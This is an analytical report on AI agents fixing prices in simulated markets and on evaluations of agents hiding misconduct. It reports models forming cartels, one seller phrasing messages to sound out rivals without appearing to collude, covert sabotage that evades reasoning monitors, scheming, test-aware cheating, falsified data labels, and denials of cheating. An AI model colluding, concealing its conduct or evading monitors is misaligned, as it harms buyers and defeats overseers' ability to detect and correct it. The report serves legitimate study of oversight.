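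The other rounds show the same pattern. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its five Arena runs but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to join one. GPT-5.6 Sol won in July despite paying far more in refunds than Opus 5. These results count against the idea that the benchmark simply rewards misconduct. They do not show that the agents had stopped pursuing profit, since an agent may collude because it wrongly expects to gain from it.

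Among the Claude Opus models, however, those with higher solo profits also colluded more. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 earned the most and formed cartels. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 and colluded less, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 and did not collude. AI Engineer reports that Petersson linked Opus 4.8's lower earnings to Anthropic removing part of the training meant to develop business skills. If that training had also encouraged collusion, removing it would explain both changes. Fable 5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it earned much less than Opus 4.7 but still formed cartels often.

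### How much the counts can support

Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, which suggests that Fable 5 colludes more, but a sceptic could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. If both models had the same tendency to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.10). Researchers usually require a figure below 5% before they treat a difference as established. With twice as many runs and the same proportions (18 of 24 against 8 of 24), the figure would have been below 1%.

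The September result needs similar caution. Opus 5.5 played four games without colluding, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true collusion rate of up to about 53% a game. At that rate, it would still avoid colluding in all four games about 5% of the time, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. The same limit applies to GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7.

Opus 5.5's thirty or so refusals show that the opportunity to collude kept arising, which makes the four clean games more informative than four games in which no agent had thought of colluding. Thirty independent refusals would put the upper limit on the rate of collusion at about 10% per occasion, but these were not independent, because an agent that has written a refusal in its notes is likely to refuse again later in the same game.

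The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much clearer than the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, even though it comes from fewer games. If both had the same tendency, a split as extreme as six out of six against none out of four would occur about 0.5% of the time. The cause is still uncertain because Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed price floors itself, while Opus 5.5 played against two models that did not collude. A fair test would have both Claude models play against the same rivals.

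The solo averages are also uncertain. The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found high variance between runs, and every model had some runs that went off course. On the later leaderboard, Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094, and Opus 4.7's as $10,937 plus or minus $1,181. The $245 difference is too small to rank the two models.

### Objections and Andon's replies

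Andon has acknowledged that its samples are small. It described the finding that Fable 5 started every cartel as striking but "based on only 5 runs", and ran 24 more to make "(slightly) stronger statistical claims". It also warned against reading too much into one evaluation. Cost is probably part of the reason the samples are small. A solo year costs about $476 in fees with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon would need 29 games without collusion to lower the upper limit on Opus 5.5's collusion rate from 53% to 10%. At the solo price, Opus 5.5's fees for those games would come to nearly $14,000, not counting the fees for its rivals.

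Critics can also object that an agent instructed only to maximise its bank balance is just doing what it was told. Andon Labs made the score this simple on purpose, so that agents "know exactly what to optimize for". The company measures profit because it is concerned about capabilities. Petersson explains that many hypothetical dangers from AI would require a system to acquire capital, and the benchmark measures whether it can.

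That purpose justifies the score as a test of ability. The score is weaker evidence of how agents tend to behave, because a real employer would normally expect an agent to obey the law without being told to in every instruction. A useful comparison would be the same game with one added sentence forbidding agreements with competitors. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. An instruction against price-fixing might have a similar effect. If it did, the vending results would mostly show how agents behave when nobody mentions the limits.

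The lack of enforcement also matters because, under Becker's account of crime, an agent that sees no chance of punishment has no reason to hold back. Some of the reasoning that Andon Labs quotes fits this account. Opus 4.8 declined one proposal because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that the model avoided misconduct out of fear of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had given an ethical reason, writing that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". If Andon Labs is right, fines for collusion might have deterred Opus 4.8, but they might also have taught it to hide collusion more carefully in its emails.

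Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude in games where Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did. The models were in the same environment, so the difference in behavior must come from the models themselves.

A single run produces tens of millions of tokens, and Andon chooses which sentences to publish. A reader can't tell from a striking quotation whether the model wrote something similar every day or once a year. A passage about "plausible deniability" may be one of several ideas the model considered before acting. Andon partly addresses this by publishing counts alongside its examples and explaining what it counts as a lie. The counts are stronger evidence than the quotations, but they depend on how Andon decides that an exchange of emails amounts to a cartel. A vague message about "healthy margins" could be classified either way. Having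 a second team label the same transcripts without knowing which model wrote them would be a good check.

Andon also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells evaluations to AI developers, and TechFeed observes that part of what it offers them is finding problems that standard audits miss. Alarming results attract attention to that service. But Andon has an opposing interest too. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the company is opening Pion, its platform for businesses run by AI, to outside users, and those customers would want to hear that agents can behave. Andon says that large numbers of unattended AI businesses would increase the risk of accidents, and that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

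Andon appears to report good news as well as bad. It credited GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with clean records, called Opus 4.8 a step forward and reported Opus 5.5's refusals. Andon's interest is still a reason for another organisation to repeat the work, especially the internal simulations that produced the 9 of 12 and 4 of 12 figures.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Opus 5 looked much better in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the company's most aligned model, meaning the one that behaves most as its developer intends. According to TechFeed, Anthropic gave Opus 5 an overall score of 2.3 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 all scored higher, and Opus 5 also had the lowest rate of deception among recent models.

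The same models rank in nearly the opposite order by Andon's cartel counts. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games, Fable 5 in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The order is only approximate because the last two figures come from different simulations, but Opus 5, which is at the good end of the other ranking, has the highest collusion rate here.

Both sets of results could be accurate. An overall score combines many kinds of behaviour, and a model can improve on most of them while getting worse on one. If a model misbehaved in 5 of 100 varied scenarios and its successor in 2, the average would improve even if both of the successor's failures involved dealings with competitors. The test conditions also differed. Anthropic ran its assessment in a standard auditing environment, while the Arena gave the model rivals, a reward for profit and a management that never acted, all at once and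 for a simulated year.

Although the Arena result rests on only six games, it is more relevant than the overall score to someone deciding whether to let Opus 5 set prices. It is much less relevant to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. For a direct comparison, Anthropic would have to include a market with competitors in its audit and report the results for that scenario separately.

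## Controlled experiments on pricing agents, with and without oversight

The vending simulations could not show why one model fixed prices and another refused. In controlled experiments, the agents do little except set prices, so researchers can repeat a run many times and change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in the instructions. Researchers also write the demand formula, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly.

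Most of these experiments use the same small market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and 100 buyers choose between them or buy nothing. At the competitive price of about $1.47, each seller makes a profit of about $22 a round and 94 buyers buy something. At the monopoly price of about $1.92, each seller's profit rises to about $34 and the number of buyers who buy something falls to 73.

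Collusion should be easy to sustain here. If one seller charges $1.92, the other earns the most in that round, $41, by cutting its price to about $1.66. Under the earlier condition for a lasting agreement, a seller should not undercut the other if it values the next round's profit at more than about 40% of this round's.

### Two sellers and one changed sentence

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two sellers. Each agent saw its own sales and profit, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. It did not see the demand formula and could not send messages. Nothing in the instructions suggested colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

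The experiment compared two versions of the agent's instructions, both of which made maximising long-run profit the top priority. The "profit" version added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" version encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive prices and noted that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Each version had 21 runs of 300 rounds.

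Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions. They were much higher under the profit version, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When asked, the agents given the profit version consistently answered that a lower price sells more, so they already had the information in the other version.

Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the round again. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had originally.

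These runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, and GPT-4 is now outdated, but a 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results still hold with GPT-5.2. Other attempts have been less consistent. The consultancy Keystone tested duopolies of GPT-4o and o3-mini, and prices settled at the competitive level. Keystone names newer models and longer runs as the key differences from the GPT-4 experiment. The GPT-5.2 result is evidence against newer models as a general explanation, but run length could still matter, because 300 rounds may be too few for some agents to finish experimenting.

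*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit version again led to clearly higher prices than the undercutting version. But only about 5% of the profit version's runs ended above the monopoly price, and the average price under the undercutting version fell below the competitive level. The effect of the wording has therefore replicated better than the claim that these agents always price above the competitive level.

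### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers instead of the wording, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising profit. Two short-sighted agents priced competitively, while two patient ones charged 22% more.

Adding patient sellers eventually brought prices down. The table gives the reported rise above the competitive price. The dollar figures for three or more sellers assume the demand formula stayed the same.

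| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Reported rise | Implied average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | 22% | $1.80 |
| 3 | $1.37 | 36% | $1.86 |
| 4 | $1.33 | 11% | $1.48 |
| 5 | $1.31 | 3% | $1.35 |

Most of the jump from 22% to 36% with a third seller comes from the lower competitive price, since the average price itself rose by only about six cents. Theory predicts that a third seller makes an agreement harder to sustain, so it is still surprising that the price did not fall. The three agents did take longer to settle on a price, and with five, no lasting collusion appeared.

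Differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced the rise from 22% to 10%. When one agent had less access to its rival's past prices, the rise was 7%.

Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning program, a much simpler system that learns by trial and error which prices earn the most. Prices rose 2% if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. The researchers describe this as a breakdown of collusion because the two never settled into stable high prices. But customers paid slightly more with the 8% rise than in the unequal-data experiment, which the researchers rate as medium collusion.

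A difference in model size had almost no effect on prices. A larger and a smaller version of the model still charged 21% above the competitive price, with the smaller one following the larger one's lead. A market with several different AI models may therefore still have high prices.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu ran the forced-cut test described earlier by copying a market in the middle of a run. In one copy, they forced a seller to cut its price by 10% for one round and kept everything else, including the random numbers, the same as far as possible. They then compared the rival's next price in the two copies.

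Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the test forces one down to $1.63. A rival that also drops to $1.63 scores 1 because it has matched the whole cut. A rival that maximizes only its current profit would score between 0.29 and 0.44, so a response must score higher than that to count as punishment. The test worked on agents known to punish. When Tran and Yu told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to price cuts, it scored 1.72 after a somewhat different forced cut, and the cut lost money.

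Without such instructions, only one of nine pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished. It scored 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximizes only current profit. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of its eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level.

Several of the other agents seemed to be reacting to the numbers in their prompt. Multiplying every amount of money by ten is like changing the currency, so it should not affect a seller's strategy. But in six of seven set-ups with open models, it changed how far prices were above the competitive level. On a price index where 1 is the monopoly price, Qwen3-8B fell from 1.86 to 0.98.

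This also weakens part of the evidence on GPT-4. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's prices tended to follow its rival's earlier prices, as they would if the agents were rewarding and punishing each other. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an open model, gpt-oss-20b, after telling it to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish anyone. Tran and Yu did not run the forced-cut test on GPT-4, so whether its high prices were enforced remains unknown.

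In training experiments, two pairs of pricing agents charged the same price for different reasons. The researchers trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each model later played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, neither seller reacted when the other was forced to cut its price, so cutting was profitable. In the second, the other seller matched the cut in full and cutting lost money, though only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its prices this way.

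### Letting sellers talk

Agents that can send messages often use them to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each maximised its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents agreed on price floors by the third round. One argued at the start that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

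When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone does not establish it, because sellers of identical goods also match prices when they compete hard. The account does not report how far the matched prices were above cost or how often each outcome occurred. Anthropic links the behaviour to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. That fits the finding that some differences between sellers weaken collusion.

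*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* covers thirteen models. In each game, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send each other messages. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

These rates probably don't measure price-fixing as competition lawyers would define it. In some of the high-scoring examples, a seller and a buyer agree on a price, which is how most trade works. Under the instructions, other systems handled risk checks, so an agent might have treated compliance as outside its task. o3 was itself one of the thirteen models.

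### An auction with an overseer

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both messages and oversight. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Five sellers had metal that cost them $80 per lot, and five buyers valued it at $100 per lot. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, and the price of each trade was the midpoint between the matched bid and ask. In the main experiments, the sellers ran on GPT-4.1.

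Sellers that could message each other set higher asking prices, which became more similar over time. A second model that did not see the messages also scored these sellers' reasoning higher on intent to coordinate.

The researchers then added an overseer, another AI agent that read every message between sellers. The instructions warned sellers that they would lose their trading licence if caught colluding. If the overseer gave its highest score for collusion, the sellers received another warning and could send no more than five characters per message for the rest of the session.

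In a separate condition, sellers received an urgent message from their chief executive, who wrote that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned".

The table shows the results. Its last column is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 |
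|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The overseer lowered the average price by about $4, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The reason is less clear. Sellers may have decided not to collude, or the five-character limit may have made collusion too hard to arrange. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the limit was imposed, which supports the second explanation. One seller planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". This is a small example of how monitoring may lead an agent to hide its conduct instead of changing it.

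The overseer made almost no difference to prices under urgency. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers prioritized pleasing their boss over avoiding punishment. But the chief executive's message also changed what sellers were judged on. A seller scored on its average price per trade has a reason to hold out for $96 even if it sells very little, and it can do so without coordinating with anyone. The researchers accept that urgency may have made sellers reluctant to lower prices without making them collude. An experiment that applied the same pressure to total profit would distinguish between the two explanations.

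Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that the more often sellers colluded, the less they earned. A possible explanation is that, in the estimated trades, sellers with messages made more on each lot but sold about half as many, because buyers would not pay their prices.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Total profit was probably between $381 and $521 with messages and between $385 and $919 without them (95% intervals), so the true averages could easily be equal. In other comparisons, more coordination went with higher profit. The overseer reduced both, and GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and earned more ($603 against $536), though those intervals also overlap. These results, like those of the vending tests, do not clearly show that collusion raised profit.

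Agrawal and colleagues set the competitive price at $90, halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But at any price between $80 and $100, all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy. Supply therefore equals demand across the whole range, and in theory $90 is no more competitive than any other price in it. An average of $96 shows that sellers gained more from the trades than buyers did, but it does not show by itself that they suppressed competition. Changes in price between conditions are better evidence of that than the distance from $90.

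### Logging, revision and veto

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez studied a pricing duopoly in which a regulator could intervene while the agents set prices. They compared three forms of oversight: passive logging, a single request to revise a price, and a hard veto. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini.

No intervention worked best for every model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. For DeepSeek-Chat V3, the request to revise was more effective and pushed prices below that level. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three interventions. Overall, the veto lowered the price index by an estimated 0.89, and the request to revise lowered it by an estimated 0.46. A regulator that relied on those figures would choose the less effective intervention for DeepSeek and overestimate the effect on GPT-5.4 mini.

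Anto and Vazquez trace the differences to how each agent treated the regulator's price cap in its notes. DeepSeek treated it as a target to overshoot, while GPT-5.4 mini priced just under it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about the lower price as though it had discovered that price in the market, so a monitor reading its notes could conclude that the agent was competing freely when it was responding to a veto.

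### A warning compared with a real loss of profit

A warning may fail because it does not reduce the agent's profit. Garra compared a warning that the market was monitored with a penalty that did reduce profit. The penalty grew with the amount a seller had overcharged over time and with the estimated chance of detection. The program subtracted this expected penalty every round, so the agent saw a lower profit but was never told that a regulator existed.

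Under the profit version of the instructions, the index was 0.57 without intervention, 0.24 with the warning and 0.08 with the penalty. The corresponding prices were $1.73, $1.58 and $1.51. Prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs after the warning and in three of seven with the penalty. With only seven runs per condition, the difference between the warning and the penalty is suggestive at best.

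A hidden penalty can lower prices without the agents knowing that anyone is watching. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator. They had apparently only learned that high prices earned less. Agents that don't know about a regulator also have no reason to hide what they are doing from it. Real firms would know about the fines they faced, so this advantage would probably disappear outside the laboratory.

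Garra also tried adding a third seller that set random prices near the old competitive price. This had the largest effect and pushed both original sellers' prices below the new competitive level. Oversight is therefore not the only way to lower prices, though a regulator usually can't create a new competitor on demand.

### Honest reasoning and high prices

Lee and Park (2026) argue in *Faithful yet Collusive* that a monitor cannot catch collusion by reading agents' written reasoning alone. They ran nine models as sellers in pairs, and eight of those models also in groups of three. They checked whether each model's reasoning was faithful, meaning that it matched what the model did.

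The study measured two kinds of faithfulness. Structural faithfulness concerns the causes of a price. In the two-seller games, another model read each round's reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as "my rival's cut will reduce my sales". Statistical tests then checked the data for the same links, mainly by testing whether past values of one quantity helped predict another. The score is high if the stated and measured links agree.

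Intent faithfulness compares the agent's reasoning with its prices on whether it was competing or cooperating. A word search labelled each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. A separate rule labelled each price competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if above it and neutral if roughly equal. The score compares the overall shares of the three labels in the reasoning with those in the prices, from 0 if the shares are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

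Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model by profit, and its stated intent closely matched its prices, with a gap of 0.10. GPT-5 had the highest structural score and also earned more than the competitive profit. Lee and Park conclude that a model can reason faithfully and still collude.

Faithfulness measures whether an agent's words match its actions, so an agent can be faithful and still do harm. For example, an agent might write that it will stay at $1.90 because a cut would start a price war, and then do so. Its reasoning is accurate, but its customers still overpay. A monitor that looks only for contradictions between words and actions would find nothing wrong.

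The measurements are less convincing. Two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price are labelled "neutral", because neither is above or below the other, and so are two sellers that both stay at the competitive price. The intent score therefore can't detect the most stable form of collusion. It also compares totals rather than individual rounds. An agent would get a perfect score even if it wrote cooperatively but priced competitively in the first half of a run, then did the reverse in the second.

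Stable prices distort the structural score too. If a rival's price never moves, no statistical test can show that the agent was tracking it. In one three-seller run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned every rival in its reasoning, but the tests detected only one of the six possible links between sellers' prices. Lee and Park treat this mismatch as unfaithful reasoning, but it may instead result from successful collusion keeping prices stable. In their example of the model's pricing, it reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there.

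The two-seller profit scores are probably too high as well. Lee and Park put the competitive profit at 0.183 per buyer and the monopoly profit at 0.316, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337 at the prices they list. With their figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 1.04 under one set of instructions, which would mean it earned more than a monopolist could. Using the higher benchmarks lowers its average score from 0.98 to about 0.79, GPT-5's from 0.56 to 0.30 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.08. The three-seller benchmarks are nearly correct, and all three models score above zero in the three-seller tests (0.36, 0.27 and 0.19), so the main finding still holds, but in a weaker form.

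### Can a monitor detect collusion by reading?

This evidence does not establish the claim in Lee and Park's subtitle that chain-of-thought monitoring "cannot detect collusion". They found that faithfulness scores did not predict collusion, but they never gave the reasoning to a monitor and asked it to find the colluding agents. The finding also rests on only nine models. With so few, a rank correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and theirs was −0.30.

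Some of their findings suggest that reading the models' reasoning would have helped. They accept that a regulator could have identified coordination by the Claude models from the reasoning alone. They also found no cooperative language in any of the open models, most of which earned less than the competitive profit, so even a crude search for such language would have separated the Claude sellers from those models. The search would have missed Mistral 7B, which scored slightly above zero, but Mistral 7B was not above the competitive level on the corrected two-seller figures.

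Other experiments give better reasons to doubt that an agent's talk of price wars reveals how it sets prices. In Tran and Yu's tests, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16%. Only GPT-5.2 retaliated, so a monitor that flagged such talk would have raised false alarms about the others. The amount of talk is also a poor guide to prices. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars from DeepSeek-V3.1, nearly seven times as many as Fish and colleagues found from GPT-4 in the same number of runs, possibly because DeepSeek wrote more overall. The DeepSeek agents nevertheless charged lower prices than the GPT-4 agents.

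Anto and Vazquez compared three things a monitor could read: the agent's private notes, its public justification for a price, and a form on which it disclosed its own conduct. The public justification sometimes left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and in other cases the notes did not reveal the strategy either. An agent writes its notes to help itself set the next price and has no particular reason to make them useful to an auditor. The disclosure form was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable across all the models.

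Even a monitor that read an agent's reasoning correctly could be wrong about whether other sellers were enforcing a high price, because the reasoning contains only the agent's guess about how they would respond to a price cut. An agent may keep its price high because it expects a price war that its rival would never start.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Lee and Park's subtitle. Reasoning can reveal an agent's plan, and the experiments that replaced GPT-4's notes show that the plan can affect the price. But establishing collusion also requires price data and, ideally, a forced price cut. None of these experiments tested monitoring directly. A direct test would use runs in which a forced cut had already shown which agents punish price cuts, give monitors only the agents' reasoning, and count both the colluding agents they missed and the competing agents they wrongly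 accused.

### Small markets, older models and weak penalties

The simplicity of these experiments makes them easy to interpret but also limits them. Sellers usually have identical costs, and buyers in the pricing games follow a fixed formula. Two sellers is the most common setup and among the most favourable to collusion. With five sellers, Keppo and colleagues measured a rise of only 3%. A result from two identical agents is therefore a poor estimate for a crowded market, although it may be a fair one for a street with two petrol stations that use the same software.

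Most of the models are also old. The main results on prompt wording come from GPT-4, and those on auctions come from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models differ so much that these results can't be assumed to hold for newer ones. None of the experiments has separate results for the Claude models that formed cartels in the vending tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected collusion on grounds of "ethics and integrity" in Andon Labs' simulation, but was the most collusive of the nine models in Lee and Park's experiment. The kind of collusion available may explain the difference. The vending agents could propose a cartel by email, which a model can easily recognise as wrong, while the pricing agents could only watch each other's prices and keep their own high. Training a model to refuse illegal agreements may not stop it from keeping prices high without an agreement, which is mostly legal. If so, a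 model's refusal to collude explicitly would be weak evidence of how it sets prices when it can't send messages.

The penalty is the weakest part of these designs. In the auction, the instructions threatened agents with losing their trading licence, but the sanction the researchers describe imposing was a limit on messages. Garra's penalty did reduce profit, but the agents did not know about it. None of these experiments combined a monitor that agents knew about with a fine that directly reduced their profit. Theory predicts that some agents would start to hide their collusion under those conditions.

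## Tests of whether agents hide misconduct

Other evaluators have tested concealment more directly than the pricing experiments did. They give an agent a chance to break a rule, record everything it does, and then check what it disclosed and what a monitor noticed. The result means different things depending on whether the evaluator told the agent to conceal its actions, provoked it into doing so, or only watched for concealment.

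### What each kind of test can show

A capability test might use an agent that keeps a company's books and needs a manager's approval for any payment over $1,000. The evaluator orders the agent to make an unapproved payment without the monitor noticing. If the agent succeeds, the company can't rely on that monitor to stop an agent that wants to hide something. Success isn't evidence that this agent would want to hide a payment, because it was ordered to. A failure is reassuring only if the agent tried its best.

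A test of elicited propensity puts the agent in a conflict instead of giving it an order. The evaluator might tell the agent that a supplier must have $5,000 by tonight, and make the manager unavailable to approve the payment. If the agent pays anyway and leaves the payment out of its report, it has concealed a breach it could have admitted. This shows that pressure can produce concealment in that model. The rate of concealment is harder to interpret because it depends on how much pressure the evaluator applied.

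A test of spontaneous propensity gives the agent its normal bookkeeping tasks and no special reason to break the rule against unapproved payments. If the agent still makes such a payment and hides it, an employer has good reason to expect the same behavior at work. Such cases are usually rare, so the evaluator may need thousands of runs to find any, and then has to separate them from honest mistakes.

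In many tests, the behavior is neither fully elicited nor fully spontaneous. For example, an evaluator who picks ordinary tasks because earlier models cheated on them has added some pressure.

### Models told to hide something

*Covert Capabilities* summarizes part of the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. It describes a test in which models had to keep a password secret, even in their reasoning, while an investigator questioned them for more than 100 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 had kept the secret in about 20% of conversations at turn 120. For Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model, the rate was close to 0% by turn 60 to 80.

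A model could do well in a short version of this test and still fail the long one. If the risk of a slip is the same at every turn, a model that keeps 20% of its secrets for 120 turns has a 1.3% risk of revealing each one per turn. An agent that works for days has many more chances to reveal a secret than one that answers a single question.

The same card covers tests in which a model had to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. In the baseline condition, it succeeded without detection 5.4% of the time on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 1.2% of the time on Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Mythos Preview could not reliably perform complex covert tasks.

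GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, was better at hiding misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told the model to sabotage a reconstructed copy of OpenAI's systems during normal coding work and to keep the sabotage hidden. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning missed sabotage by Astra substantially more often than sabotage by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that also saw the model's actions, and that OpenAI had tuned to miss as little as possible, caught nearly all of the sabotage.

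OpenAI also measured how well models control what they write in their chain of thought by giving them harmless instructions, such as to write only in lowercase. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. An agent with as much control as Astra could more easily leave out incriminating text, although writing in lowercase is not itself concealment. The evidence so far suggests that Astra still can't hide reasoning that a task requires.

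A model that gets caught more often isn't necessarily more honest. On one SHADE-Arena task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra leaked the same confidential figures, and a monitor given only their actions caught Astra more often. OpenAI attributes this to Astra being worse at hiding the leak, not to it having less intent to hide it.

### Models with a reason to hide something

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, studied "covert actions," in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and failing a test on purpose. The researchers used 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments. In one scenario, a model found a document indicating that developers would not deploy it if it did too well in chemistry.

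*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports the results of training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a short set of written principles before acting. The principles included commitments not to act covertly or deceive. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

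The training also made the models better at recognising tests, which could have improved their results without making them more honest. To check this, the researchers altered the models' reasoning to strengthen or weaken their belief that they were being tested. The models took covert actions less often when they believed they were in a test and more often when they did not.

Recognising tests alone probably can't explain the whole reduction. Suppose the training had only taught o3 to spot tests, and o3 behaved perfectly when it spotted one and as before when it didn't. For the rate to fall from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests. That seems like a lot, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and nobody can count those cases from its written reasoning.

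Later work has found a stronger effect of test recognition in at least one model. peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. A developer who saw only the second result would have underestimated the cheating nearly fivefold. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes those two models as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Mythos 5.2 may well respond in the same way. The experiment covered only one environment and did not measure whether the models hid their cheating.

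Apollo has since tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to provoke misconduct. One was a simulated research project on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes hid the falsification from the person asking by repeating the false claims or failing to correct them.

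For another 20,000 runs, Apollo added an explanation to the prompt of how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, Apollo should have seen about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. Astra may have falsified labels to protect welfare, and stopped when it learned that false labels would harm it. Or the added text may have made accuracy seem more important.

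Between 41% and 51% of Astra's samples mentioned the possibility of a test, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. Apollo therefore does not consider Astra's low rate of misconduct substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also incomplete, because Apollo could not read that model's reasoning to see how often it mentioned a possible test.

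### Models given ordinary work

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The denials are stronger evidence of concealment than the cheating, because an agent can take a forbidden shortcut openly. They are not conclusive, since a model may sincerely regard its shortcut as legitimate. "Most" refers to the five models, so it does not show what share of individual runs ended in a denial.

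OpenAI looked for misconduct in more typical work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the final step, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor graded each result and flagged severe misconduct in 34 of Astra's (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). With this many tasks, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

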